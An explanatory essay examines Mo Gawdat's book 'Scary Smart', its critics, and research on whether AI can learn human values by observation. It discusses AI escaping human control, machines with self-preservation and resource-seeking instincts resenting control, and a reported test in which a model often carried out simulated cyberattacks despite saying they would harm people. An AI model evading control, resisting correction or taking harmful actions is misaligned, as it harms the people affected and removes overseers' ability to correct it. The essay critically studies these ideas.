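# Mo Gawdat's "Scary Smart" thesis: that humanity must raise AI as good parents

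## What does Scary Smart argue?

*Scary Smart: The Future of Artificial Intelligence and How You Can Save Our World* is a 2021 book by Mo Gawdat, an Egyptian author and former Google executive. It is about superintelligence, AI that exceeds the best humans at practically every mental task. Gawdat believes that such AI is coming, that nobody will be able to control it, and that it will learn its values from the human behaviour it observes, much as a child learns from its parents. He therefore holds ordinary people responsible for how it behaves. Researchers use the term alignment for the underlying problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend and value. Gawdat's answer is a popular form of value learning, in which a machine acquires human values from evidence instead of having them written in by hand.

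*Scary Smart* appeared about a year before ChatGPT and is written for general readers. Gawdat (2022) opens the German edition by predicting that experts will criticise the book, and says he wrote it because their view of AI is specialised.

Gawdat studied civil engineering and worked for IBM, NCR and Microsoft before joining Google in 2007. He led its expansion into emerging markets, then became chief business officer of Google X, the company's laboratory for experimental projects such as self-driving cars. In The Singju Post's *Ex-Google Officer Finally Speaks Out On The Dangers Of AI!*, the transcript of a 2023 podcast, he describes that job as connecting innovative technology with the real world. He had programmed since childhood, but at Google X he observed AI research as a senior manager rather than doing it himself.

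### How a model learns

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Developers give it training data (text, images or recorded behaviour) and have it predict some part of that data. When a prediction is wrong, a procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the next one more accurate. A model can also learn by trial and error, without examples of good behaviour. It tries different actions, and training makes the ones that earn a high score, called a reward, more likely. Language models learn in both ways. In pretraining, they first learn to predict a very large body of mostly human text. In post-training, developers then shape their behaviour with chosen examples, ratings and rewards. After that, the numbers normally stay fixed until the developers train the model again.

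### The grippers and the yellow ball

Gawdat traces his change of mind to a room of robot arms at Google X. Engineers had put trays of children's toys in front of the arms and left them to work out how to pick things up. They failed for weeks. Then one arm picked up a soft yellow ball and held it up to the camera, and soon all the arms could do the same.

Gawdat's accounts differ in their details. In Hugo Rifkind's interview with him for *The Times*, every arm could pick up the ball the next day and any object two days later. In the 2023 podcast, the first success came on a Friday after lunch, and by Monday every arm was picking up every yellow ball. Gawdat also called that first success a coincidence of the sort that a million attempts will eventually produce. The speed struck him because children need years to learn the same skill, and he concluded that the machines were also children who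 learned very fast.

Gawdat does not name the experiment. The published work that fits best is *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016). The match is a reasonable inference, because Levine thanks colleagues at X in *Deep Learning for Robots* (2016), Google's own account of the project, and *Mo Gawdat* (Walker & Dunlop, 2022), a webcast interview about the book, dates the yellow ball to 2016.

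The researchers ran between 6 and 14 arms at a time and collected over 800,000 grasp attempts in two months. Each arm reached into a bin of household and office objects, closed its gripper and recorded whether it had caught anything. It checked whether the fingers had failed to close fully, and compared pictures of the bin before and after it dropped whatever it held. From this data, a neural network learned to predict how likely a grasp was to succeed, given a camera image and a proposed movement. The arms then chose the movements with the highest predicted chance of success.

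Random movements succeeded 10 to 30 per cent of the time, depending on the objects, and the rate rose gradually to about 70 per cent by the end of data collection. When Levine and colleagues trained the network on roughly the first eighth of the attempts, it still failed on nearly half of its first 30 grasps in a test with unfamiliar objects. With half the data it failed on a quarter, and with all of it on 17.5 per cent. Gawdat is right that the arms pooled what they learned, since they all sent data to one network and received the improved version, but one lucky grasp would have been a single entry among hundreds of thousands. *How Robots Can Acquire New Skills from Their Shared Experience* (Levine, Lillicrap and Kalakrishnan, 2016) took up such pooling again that October.

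For the book's thesis, it matters more that people did almost nothing in the experiment beyond switching the system on and changing the objects in the bins. The arms learned to grasp from their own trials and successes, without being shown how or watching anyone. Levine also compares them with a child, but only in the time each takes to acquire a motor skill. In Rifkind's interview, Gawdat moves within a few sentences from arms that learn quickly, to children, to children who are observing us and will not like what they see. The experiment supports the first of those steps but has no bearing on the last.

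### The scheme of the book

Gawdat condenses the book into a formula, "3 × 3 leads to 3 + 3". Three inevitable events, three instincts and three qualities of the machines lead to three pivotal facts and three things for readers to do. He holds these last three back until the end of the book, so the last row of the table reconstructs them from his article on the website of his publisher, Pan Macmillan, *Mo Gawdat on the unstoppable growth of artificial intelligence*, and from a summary by the book-digest service Shortform.

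| Part of the scheme | Content |
|---|---|
| Inevitables | AI will come and nobody can stop it. It will become more intelligent than people. Mistakes will happen that may cause suffering. |
| Instincts | The machines will do whatever their self-preservation requires, amass resources compulsively, and be creative. |
| Qualities | They will be conscious, emotional and moral. |
| Pivotal facts | People can never restrain machines far smarter than themselves, though they can influence them early on. Little time remains. The power to shape the outcome lies with ordinary people, not with developers or owners. |
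| Things to do | Demand AI that does good. Set the machines a good example. Love them as one loves children. |

Gawdat defines the three qualities broadly. In the 2023 podcast, he defines fear as the judgement that a future moment is less safe than the present one. He defines consciousness as awareness of oneself and one's surroundings. A machine could meet both definitions by calculation alone, so meeting them would not show whether it feels anything.

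### Superman and the three stages

The book's central comparison is between AI and Superman as a child who has just landed on Earth with extraordinary powers. Jonathan and Martha Kent adopt him and teach him to use his powers for the good of others, and he becomes a hero. Gawdat argues that aggressive, greedy and selfish parents would have raised a supervillain with the same powers. In the Walker & Dunlop interview, he describes a bad father who notices that the boy can see through walls and takes him to rob a bank.

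The Kents, however, knew they were raising a child and set out to teach him. There were only two of them, and they broadly agreed with each other. In Gawdat's version, the parents are several billion people, most of whom don't know they are raising AI, and it learns from their conduct whether or not they intend to teach it.

Gawdat compares AI's development to a child growing up. He says the machines are infants now and look up to people to learn what they should do. They will then go through an angry adolescence, resenting people who keep trying to control them after they have outgrown control. Finally, they will become adults, wiser than their parents and well disposed towards life in general. Gawdat told webcast host Willy Walker that he wrote the whole book as a warning about the teenage years.

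### The argument in seven premises

Gawdat does not number his steps. Set out in order, they come to seven.

1. *Superintelligence is coming.* Gawdat expects machines that are smarter than people across the board by 2029. By 2049 he expects them to be a billion times smarter than the cleverest human, a gap he likens to that between Einstein and a housefly. One reason is exponential growth. He likes the story of the Human Genome Project, which had sequenced 1 per cent of the genome after seven years. Sceptics foresaw centuries more work, while the futurist Ray Kurzweil saw that seven more doublings would finish it. His other reason is rivalry. If Google builds AI then Meta must, and if China does then America must, because nobody trusts the other side to stop.

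2. *Nobody can control it.* People have proposed firewalls, laws, sealed boxes and limits on the power supply. Gawdat replies that the cleverest hacker in the room always finds a way round such barriers, and that the cleverest hacker will soon be a machine. Nor does he expect a treaty to work as it might for nuclear weapons, since anyone can learn to write AI code and release it on the internet.

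3. *It will act from values.* Intelligence supplies options, and something else has to choose among them. A machine with the task of solving global warming might decide to curb wasteful living, or to get rid of humanity. Gawdat's human example is a young woman who will dress conservatively if she grows up in the Middle East and wear a G-string if she grows up beside Copacabana beach. She is equally intelligent in both places.

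4. *It learns its values by observing people.* Gawdat argues that the data people feed to a machine now determine its decisions, where the programmer's code once did. He cites the chatbots Tay and Alice and the MIT experiment Norman, all of which turned nasty on nasty material. He also imagines IBM's Watson, which read four million documents to win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, going back over its reading to find out what people are like. But he describes another kind of learning as well. His machines chase reward and avoid punishment, and his picture of a child fitting blocks into holes is one of trial and error. In the Pan Macmillan article he even writes that AI will think like economists, sales executives, soldiers, politicians and corporations instead of like the average human. That would leave a good deal of the upbringing to whoever sets the goals.

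5. *After release, the data people supply is the only influence on it.* This strong version comes from the Walker & Dunlop interview, where Gawdat denies that developers, owners, governments or regulators have any influence once a system has launched. In the book's introduction he says, more cautiously, that the developer no longer has full control. His evidence comes mainly from recommendation systems. He once liked an Instagram video of a girl playing the guitar solo from "Hotel California", and by the next morning his feed, until then full of cats, consisted of girls playing music. No employee of Instagram had decided that.

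6. *One or two per cent of people behaving well can change what it concludes.* The figure comes from the same interview. Gawdat thinks most people are decent but that the record hides it, because the news reports the one woman who hit her husband and leaves out the 7,000 who kissed theirs. A small minority who behave well in public could therefore put doubt in the machine's mind. He offers no calculation. In the Pan Macmillan article, moreover, he admits that his own careful clicking makes no difference to the bigger picture while only a minority does the same. The two statements can both hold if they concern different kinds of learning. A few good people are enough to refute the proposition that all humans are cruel. A system that merely estimates how often people are cruel would hardly move.

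7. *A mature intelligence will favour life and abundance.* Gawdat regards life itself as the most intelligent thing on the planet. People who want safety from tigers drive the tigers out, whereas nature makes more gazelles, and both species carry on. Competition over scarce goods looks to him like a symptom of limited intelligence, which a better mind would outgrow. Such a mind would see no point in killing a million people to settle a war.

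The seventh premise is hard to reconcile with the others. If the adult machine will be benevolent however it is raised, its upbringing mainly affects how long and how dangerous its adolescence is. Pan Macmillan's article fits that reading, as Gawdat writes there that AI will find the right answers on its own and that people need to speed it along or at least stop getting in its way. Yet in the book's introduction, he pictures himself by a campfire in 2055, either hiding from the machines or enjoying the leisure they have provided, and says that the reader's choices over the next ten years will determine which happens.

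### What he asks of readers

In the Pan Macmillan article, Gawdat tells readers to search for what they need and never click on recommended content or advertisements. He asks them not to like or share anything they know to be fake, make deepfakes, or retouch their own photographs. He wants them to object publicly to AI used for selling, spying, gambling and killing, including weapons that kill on behalf of their own country, and to AI used to discriminate in lending or hiring. He also calls for a boycott of companies that put AI to sinister uses. He counts the major social media firms among them, but by a boycott he means using their good parts and avoiding the bad. He thinks good uses deserve praise, so he recommends self-driving cars and translation tools and asks readers to post about every friendly or healthy application they find.

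This list relies on two different mechanisms. One is ordinary consumer pressure. If enough people refuse the next iPhone until it offers a real benefit, Apple will design a different phone, and if people welcome only useful AI, developers will build more of it. This pressure doesn't depend on machines having values or observing people, but it does depend on companies having power over what they sell. That is hard to reconcile with the fifth premise unless the pressure applies only to products they haven't launched yet.

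The other mechanism is teaching the machine directly. Gawdat skips irrelevant advertisements so that the system learns not to show them, and lets persistent ones run to use up the advertiser's budget and confuse the software. He wants people to register their support for good so widely that "the smart ones" understand it, by which he means the machines, not the politicians. His appeal in the Walker interview for people to treat each other as good parents do in front of their children is also part of this mechanism. The mechanism depends on the fourth premise, and the example of recommendation systems is not enough to show that it works, because a feed can stop offering someone videos of women doing squats by learning what that person will watch, without learning that anything is right or wrong.

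Gawdat's last recommendation is to treat AI with courtesy and love. Shortform reports that he advises people to say "please" and "thank you" to AI, because it must feel loved and trusted if it is to love and trust them in return. In a passage quoted in Goodreads' *Scary Smart Quotes*, he promises to love the machines as a good father loves noisy, expensive and defiant children, hoping only that they will love him back. He told Rifkind that he realised while writing the book that he loved the machines unconditionally, much as he loved his daughter Aya and his son Ali, who died at 21 after a routine operation.

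## How was the book received, and what has Gawdat said since?

Of the roughly 3,300 readers who have rated *Scary Smart* on Goodreads, 65 per cent gave it four or five stars and 9 per cent gave it one or two. Pan Macmillan markets it as a *Sunday Times* Business Book of the Year and quotes the author Elizabeth Day, who calls Gawdat her "life guru". The bookseller World of Books carries praise from other popular authors. Peter Diamandis, the founder of the XPRIZE Foundation, also endorsed the book, though Gawdat describes him as a friend. This praise is not evidence about how machines acquire values.

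One Goodreads reviewer, who had worked in IT for over 30 years, wrote that the book made her want to be a better human being and believe that she could tip the balance herself, which is the effect Gawdat wanted. She also concluded from it that most coders are white men, that AI is absorbing their culture, and that the field needs a wider range of people. Another reviewer quotes a passage in which Gawdat calls AI "a replica of the masculine geek mind" that a powerful few have set to selling, spying, killing and gambling. Both points are hard to reconcile with his claim that ordinary people are in charge.

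Gawdat had expected experts to object, but many objections came from the general readers he wrote for, and most concerned his remedy. The reviewer who quoted that passage compared the remedy to using a fly swatter against a nuclear warhead. He added that Gawdat's advice to be discerning online might suit people who remember life before the internet, but not those growing up now. Another reviewer pointed out that people troll AI whenever they get the chance. This is a problem for Gawdat's estimate that one or two per cent of people could change what AI concludes about humanity by behaving well, since the same number behaving badly could presumably reverse the change. A musician who reviewed the book in December 2021 instead doubted its premise and expected AI to fizzle out, but events since then have supported Gawdat on that point.

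### Rifkind's objection

Rifkind made the complaint about the remedy more precisely. He came away from his interview "half-convinced", believing in the threat but not in the solution. Gawdat had already given up on changing the advertisers, social media companies and warmongers who put AI to use. Rifkind asked why it should be any easier to change everybody else than to change those few thousand people. Gawdat replied that it isn't, but that it is the only way.

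This concedes the objection, because Rifkind doubted that the plan would work, and the only available plan can still fail. Calling it the only plan also assumes, as Gawdat does, that nobody can control superintelligence and that developers lose their influence once a system is released. Anyone who doubts either premise can try to control the machines or the companies instead.

Gawdat could have given better answers. He could have said that he needs only one or two per cent of people, though that is still 80 to 160 million. He could also have said that the incentives differ, because companies and armies lose a race if they stop, while people can be polite online without falling behind anyone. But one polite person makes no visible difference, so people have little reason to keep it up. The few thousand are also easier to reach in one important respect, because laws, courts and shareholders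 can single them out.

In an interview on Steven Bartlett's podcast *The Diary of a CEO* on 4 August 2025, Gawdat explained why he had given up on them (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025). He described Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, and Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory DeepMind, as deeply ethical people who have no choice. He said Pichai would breach his legal duty to shareholders if he stopped advancing AI. That overstates the law, which gives company directors wide discretion, but the pressure of competition is real. This pressure is also a problem for Gawdat's thesis. If good values do not stop Pichai and Hassabis from taking part in a race that Gawdat thinks dangerous, a well-raised AI working for a competing company or government might do harm for the same reason.

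### Can good parents raise a bad Superman?

The futurist Adam Ford is more sympathetic. He agrees with Gawdat that an AI's moral motivation matters more than containing it, but warns that the parenting image oversimplifies. A superintelligence may well need good values but be unable to learn them the way a child does.

In a blog post about the book, Bradley Wogsland (2023), a software developer and father of four, found the comparison with raising children appealing but naive. He asked why AI should not turn out like the boy in *Brightburn*, a 2019 horror film in which a kind couple adopt a child from space with Superman's powers, and he becomes a killer. Neither this story nor Superman's is evidence about AI. They start from nearly the same situation and end in opposite ways, so the comparison cannot tell us which ending to expect. That depends on whether a machine's learning process responds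 to good examples as a child's does, which is a technical question.

Wogsland also thought that Gawdat underestimated how far AI would compete with people for resources. He disliked the call to love AI and thank it, in which he saw a servile future for humanity. It reminded him of the end of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, when the broken hero loves Big Brother. Gawdat means the love of a parent, but the parents in his analogy expect to lose control of the child within a few years. Love given partly in the hope of good treatment from something far more powerful does resemble appeasement, even if Gawdat feels it sincerely.

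### From saving the world to living through it

By the August 2025 interview, Gawdat thought *Scary Smart* had proved "shockingly accurate". Two years earlier, he had told Bartlett that people could still act to change course, but now he believed that a period of dystopia was unavoidable. He expected it to last 12 to 15 years, with a clear slide beginning in 2027, and to upend freedom, work, human connection and the distribution of power. After that he expected a utopia. He still said that changing direction was entirely up to humanity, but he doubted that people were aware enough to do it.

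He had also changed his view of the main danger. In the book, he mainly fears machines that learn bad values from people and then escape control. In 2025, he described a "human-induced dystopia using AI", in which superintelligent systems report to stupid leaders who use them for war, surveillance and profit. On this view, the danger for the next decade or so is that AI will obey its owners, so teaching it good values by example would help only if it then refused bad orders.

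Press coverage reflected this change of emphasis. In *AI is gutting workforces*, a *Fortune* report on the interview, Burleigh (2025) led with Gawdat's prediction that AI would replace chief executives as well as their staff. She also reported his view that the problem is humanity's values, above all capitalism, and his wish for AI to replace "evil" leaders, but she did not mention raising AI.

Gawdat expects rivalry to cause that takeover. If China hands its arsenal to AI, he argued, America will have to do the same, and leaders everywhere will delegate their decisions to machines to keep up. In the book, rivalry is the reason nobody can stop AI, but by 2025 he also saw it as the solution, because he thinks a sufficiently intelligent machine will reject a harmful goal. He believes that even if its owners told it to reduce humanity from seven billion people to one, it would eventually conclude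 that the objective was wrong.

He bases this on what he calls the minimum energy principle. He says that the universe tends towards disorder, that intelligence brings order to it, and that more intelligent beings waste less in doing so. War wastes energy, explosives, money and people, which gives him a new reason for the book's prediction that a mature AI will avoid it. Bartlett objected that an efficient AI might not want people making demands on health services, or having children. Gawdat partly agreed, saying that AI would certainly not let Bartlett fly back and forth between London and California. But he denied that life is an inefficiency, and returned to the book's example of tigers and their prey.

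That answer is circular. Efficiency means reaching a goal with little wasted time or resources, and cannot determine which goal to have. An AI that valued human life would avoid war as wasteful, but one that wanted the land for something else might consider the people living there a waste of resources. In physics, the principle of minimum energy describes how certain systems settle into equilibrium and has nothing to do with what an intelligent being should want. The argument also contradicts the third premise of *Scary Smart*, that a machine's choices depend on its values and not on its intelligence.

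### What is left of the parenting

Gawdat still holds the old thesis in the 2025 interview, but it plays a smaller role. Near the end, he lists four skills for the years ahead: learning to work with AI, connecting with other people, questioning what one hears, and magnifying ethics. He wants people to get close to AI so that it knows the good side of humanity, and to magnify ethics so that it learns what being human is like. He still believes most people are decent, and guesses that 98 per cent of those he knows would never hit anyone in the face.

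He had meanwhile begun teaching AI more directly. With an engineer named Senad and several AI systems, he was building Emma Love, a start-up meant to help people find a partner and stay together. He hoped it would also show AI that people care about love, so that AI would not set them against each other once it was in charge. It is unclear how lessons from one relationship service would reach whatever system ends up running the world. The project also makes Gawdat a developer, and he wrote in his book that developers are not in charge of the outcome.

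His attitude to governments also changed. The publisher's description of *Scary Smart* has Gawdat saying the book is not for "the policy makers who claim they can regulate it", and in the book he expected that no treaty would work for AI as one might for nuclear weapons. In 2025 he cited nuclear non-proliferation as proof that rivals can cooperate when they all face destruction. He called for scientists from every country to build AI together in an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics. He also wanted people to press their governments to prepare for job losses.

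In June 2026, again on *The Diary of a CEO*, Gawdat said that he feared people directing AI against others more than AI turning on people. He had begun approaching political leaders, which comes close to conceding Rifkind's point, since it means trying to change some of the few thousand. He still urged users to put pressure on AI companies by choosing products on ethical grounds, one of his two original ways for ordinary people to influence AI.

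Gawdat's next book, *Alive* (2026), completes the shift from prevention to coping. The subtitle of *Scary Smart* included the words "How You Can Save Our World", while the new subtitle is "A Human's Guide to Living in the World of AI". The publisher announced the British hardback for 15 October 2026, and Booktopia, an Australian bookseller, lists the e-book for 2 March 2027. Gawdat wrote it with Trixie, an AI character he assembled from several AI platforms, and he calls the book a survival guide. According to the publisher's description, the problem is the values of those who wield AI's power, and the book offers a thirteen-step framework for coping by being "more human than ever".

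Gawdat made similar public statements later in 2026. In September, the Greek site Techblog reported his prediction that AI would make the world unrecognisable by the end of 2027, mainly through agents that can carry out long tasks. Around the start of December, he spoke at a press conference in Baku, which *The Astana Times* covered in *Mo Gawdat Calls for Rethinking Education in Age of AI* (2026). He said that technology was outpacing human wisdom, ethics and empathy, and that the main obstacles to abundance were institutional and cultural, since the people who run existing systems have little reason to change them. He wanted schools to set some tasks without AI, then much harder ones with it, and to teach students to deal with others more empathetically. His reported remarks in Baku present empathy as a skill people need for dealing with one another, whereas *Scary Smart* argues that people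 should be kinder partly because the machines are watching.

### Others who use the family image

In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks whom Gawdat has interviewed for a documentary, proposed reversing the parental roles by giving AI maternal instincts toward people. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother, and it works because evolution made her care. Hinton wants researchers to build such care into AI, though he admits that he does not know how. Gawdat hopes AI will come to love people because they loved it and behaved well, whereas Hinton's proposal depends on engineering rather than on how the public behaves.

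De Kai, an AI researcher known for his work on machine translation, holds a view much closer to Gawdat's. His book *Raising AI* (2025) also treats AI systems as children who learn from everyone, but it focuses mainly on systems people already use, such as the algorithms behind social media feeds and search results. He regards each user as already a parent to many of these systems, so his case for better parenting does not depend on superintelligence arriving.

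The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who studies how children learn, questions both halves of the comparison. She regards today's large AI models as cultural technologies, like writing or libraries, that pass on what people have already found out, whereas children explore the world and test their ideas against it. In her view, caregivers also provide the safety and resources that let a child explore and form its own goals, rather than shaping it to a plan, and those goals may not be the ones its parents would have chosen.

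## Would an AI that watches people come to share their values?

"Learning values by observing" can mean three things. A parrot can imitate the swearing it hears without knowing what the words mean. An anthropologist can infer what a village holds sacred without holding it sacred herself. A child who grows up in the village usually adopts its values.

Gawdat conflates imitation, inference and adoption. In the Walker & Dunlop interview, he imagines a machine reading the replies to a tweet by Donald Trump. Someone insults the president, someone else insults that person, and so on through 30,000 hateful replies. The machine concludes that people bash anyone who disagrees with them, takes this to be their value system, and decides to do the same. Gawdat mainly fears imitation here, but his remedy needs more than imitation. If 2 per cent of the replies are polite, a machine that simply imitates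 people will be polite about 2 per cent of the time. For the polite minority to count for more, the machine has to infer that people are better than their posts, and then adopt those better values rather than merely know about them.

### From behaviour to goals

Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, starts from a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked in the opposite direction, starting from someone's behaviour and asking what reward would explain it.

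A commuter might drive for 30 minutes along the coast every morning, although the motorway would take 20. The machine starts with a map of the places she can be, the turns she can take and where each turn leads. It records what she does and assumes she chooses as well as she can. Each choice then becomes a constraint, since the coast road must give her at least as much of what she values as the motorway would. The machine searches for rewards that satisfy all the constraints. A reward for short journeys alone fails, but one that also counts sea views passes if it treats them as worth ten minutes or more of her time.

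Many other rewards also fit her choice of route. She may dislike the motorway toll or be afraid of lorries. Even a reward of zero for everything fits, because it makes every route equally good. Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy, and suggest choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

More varied evidence also helps. If the commuter stays on the coast road after the motorway drops its toll, the toll was not her reason. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) covers people who choose with a certain kind of randomness. It proves that observing them pursue the same goals in sufficiently different environments is enough to recover the reward, up to a constant that affects no choice. This is encouraging for Gawdat, whose machine would see people in every kind of situation. But the proof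 assumes that the machine already knows how people's values lead to their actions.

### Why behaviour alone does not settle values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's values into actions, including biases and weaknesses. The machine observes only the actions and must infer both the planner and the values from them. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any behaviour is compatible with any values, given a suitable planner. The proof is one line long, because one possible planner produces the same behaviour whatever the person values.

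A small example shows the difficulty. A man sees ten posts he dislikes and answers seven of them with an insult. Suppose that his chance of insulting someone is

P(insult) = 1/(1 + exp(−b·d))

where d is how much more he values insulting than staying civil, and b is how reliably he acts on his values. With b above zero, this is a common model in the field, in which people usually but not always do what they value more. Setting P to 0.7 gives b·d = ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The data fix this product and nothing else.

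| b | d | The man this describes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | He likes insulting people and usually does what he likes. |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | He loves insulting people but acts almost at random. |
| −1 | −0.85 | He values civility and keeps failing at it. |

All three men insult people seven times in ten. Watching 10,000 replies instead of ten would give a more precise value for the product, but it wouldn't separate b from d. The difference matters to a machine meant to help these men, because it should offer the man in the top row sharper insults and hold back the replies of the man in the bottom row until he has calmed down.

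Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior does not reveal what that person values. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation. Two minus signs, one for the values and one for the planner, turn a sensible account of someone into its opposite, so the two programs are almost equally long. Some absurd accounts, such as one in which a person wants exactly what he does at every moment, are about as short as any account can be. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the account most people would accept is probably longer because it has to describe human biases in detail.

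Something else has to decide between these explanations. Researchers usually assume that b is positive, so that people tend to do what they value. That rules out the explanation that the man values civility, which conflicts with Gawdat's belief that people are better than their online behaviour. Other evidence might support Gawdat. The man might apologise afterwards, delete his insults, or install a program that delays his replies. But these are also actions, and they show that he values civility only if one assumes that people mean their apologies, or that they reveal more about their values when calm than when angry.

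Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that an AI cannot learn them from observation alone. People must share many of them, since they often agree about when someone is acting against their own better judgement. But the agreement is far from complete. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

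Despite this result, Armstrong and Mindermann expect that a few well-chosen assumptions might let a machine infer the rest. A language model also picks up many such assumptions from its training data, because people often write about temptation, regret and what somebody really wanted. It can therefore predict that most readers would think the apologetic man wishes he had been civil. That prediction comes from what people write about one another's motives, and Gawdat's polite 2 per cent would add little to it. But a model could make the prediction without treating the man's wish as a goal to pursue.

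### Teaching on purpose

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes two faults in learning by watching. First, a robot that watches someone in the morning may correctly infer a desire for coffee, but it shouldn't come to want coffee itself. Second, a person who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because she doesn't stop to show where the spare supplies are.

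They therefore describe value learning as a game for two players, a human and a robot. Only the human knows what she values, but both players score points according to her values. The robot assigns a probability to each possible goal and revises these probabilities as it sees what she does. Because the players share a score, both gain when the robot learns her values, so she has a reason to teach it.

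In one of their examples, a human makes two items, each a staple or a paperclip, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to her and a paperclip 0.49. Working alone, she would make two staples. From this the robot would learn only that she prefers staples. If it began with every division of value between the two equally likely, it would now estimate a staple's value at 0.75 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own work, but the robot infers that she values the two almost equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

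In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) solved larger games of this kind and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational. The human still taught the robot, and the robot did better for her because it interpreted her actions as teaching.

This is the closest formal counterpart to the parenting Gawdat describes, and it supports his idea that people may do well to act differently when a machine is learning from them. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the robot the fixed aim of serving the human, so she teaches it only what that involves, not to care about her. The game also has only one human, whereas Gawdat's machine has billions of parents with conflicting goals.

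The human in the game has no reason to mislead the robot either, because she benefits only if it learns what she really values. But people who behave well in front of AI in the hope that it will treat them well have an incentive to seem kinder than they are, though a far cleverer machine could presumably take this into account.

### Why upbringing works on children

In chapter 12 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes people as starting with a few simple preferences, such as an aversion to pain, and innate dispositions to acquire more from experience. For example, a woman who loves her son cares about his well-being for its own sake. Her genes contain no concept of him or of well-being, but they built a brain that forms such concepts and attachments in ordinary human surroundings. Bostrom calls this process value accretion and thinks it would be hard to reproduce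 in a machine, because the dispositions behind it are complicated products of evolution.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, made a similar point in his essay *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008). The title comes from a science-fiction story in which a captain takes the lever that makes an alien ship dematerialise back to his own ship, without the machinery it controls. Yudkowsky thinks that people who want to raise an AI in a loving family make the same mistake, because they supply the kind parents but not whatever in a child responds to kindness. An AI designed to make as many paperclips as possible would still have that goal after a loving childhood. He argues that programming an AI to be nice in all circumstances would be easier than programming it to become nice if its parents are kind.

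Yudkowsky's argument also counts against part of Gawdat's warning. He thinks teenage resentment is an evolved human response too, and that an AI would not develop it merely because people tried to control it. The AI might still resist control that got in the way of its goals.

In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* (last revised January 2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes quotes Yudkowsky at length. He argues that a hypothetical AI that works like a human brain would need both human-like social instincts and suitable experience to acquire humane values. People have raised chimpanzees and wolves with great affection, and some of those people have lost limbs to the animals. A commenter on the online discussion *Nature less than nurture for AIs* makes the same point in machine learning terms, saying that an environment isn't training data until somebody specifies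 how events in it become rewards or errors.

Byrnes gives upbringing some weight. He points out that people from very different cultures end up with different ideas of a good life, and he thinks raising an AI in a loving family would probably work if it already had the right instincts. Such an AI might even learn mostly by watching videos, as long as its developers chose which people in them it should admire. He notes that children imitate people they admire and may do the opposite of people they dislike.

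Gawdat has no equivalent of this choice. He tells Walker that the world contains more people like Edith Eger, who looked after her sisters in Auschwitz, than people like Hitler. A machine that studied the history of the war would find both. The greater number of people like Eger would not by itself give the machine a reason to admire her, and a machine that did admire her would already have some of the values Gawdat wants it to learn.

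### What a language model starts with

Gawdat's best reply is that today's models are not blank slates or paperclip makers. Yudkowsky was writing when people expected to program an AI's responses by hand, and Byrnes discusses AI modelled on the brain. A language model picks up human concepts and patterns of conduct from its pretraining text, in which people tend to answer kindness with kindness and abuse with abuse. A model can reproduce both patterns without any evolved instinct, so an upbringing would have existing tendencies to shape.

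This reply considerably weakens the innate-drives objection, but it does not show that an AI would adopt the values it observes. A model can also reproduce the cruelty, flattery and revenge in the same text, so something must still make it favour the kinder patterns. Knowing what people value also does not guarantee that a model will act on it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reported for the UK AI Security Institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (October 2026) that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 often carried out cyberattacks in simulated tests, even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

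Gopnik is more hopeful about the comparison than her doubts about today's models might suggest. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, she recommends that alignment researchers learn from parents, grandparents and preschool teachers. Whether their methods would work on a machine depends on how much it can acquire, in some other way, of what a child brings to the relationship.

### Are the smartest beings the most ethical?

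If an AI doesn't adopt the values of the people it watches, Gawdat can still rely on his seventh premise, that a mature intelligence will favour life. He pictures a curve relating intelligence to ethics, with the smartest beings the most ethical. In his view, people are clever enough to do great damage but not to see that they needn't, while superintelligent machines would be further along the curve and so more ethical.

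The evidence from humans for such a curve is weak. Byrnes sees no obvious correlation between intelligence and kindness. He contrasts the mathematician Emmy Noether, by all accounts a good person, with William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor and later promoted racist theories about intelligence. Even if a correlation existed among people, he would hesitate to extend it to minds far outside the human range.

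Comparing species doesn't support his case either. In the Pan Macmillan article, Gawdat himself points out that people slaughter tens of billions of cows, chickens and sheep every year, and asks what a superintelligent cow would think of them. He could answer that humanity is at the low point of the curve, but then no one has observed an intelligence high enough to show the rise he is counting on.

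Gawdat told Walker that machines would want people to share in their abundance, just as nature keeps both tigers and gazelles. But in his description, tigers eat the weaker gazelles and others take their place. An AI could preserve humanity in the same way and still let many people die.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis opposes the curve. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, be combined with more or less any final goal. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could be very intelligent in this sense and use that skill to make paperclips. It might understand human ethics perfectly without having the goal of following it.

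Some philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant reject this picture. They hold that a fully rational being recognises moral reasons and is moved by them, so a machine that ignored them would not be fully rational. Bostrom can accept that description, since a machine that was excellent at planning would be dangerous whether or not it counted as rational.

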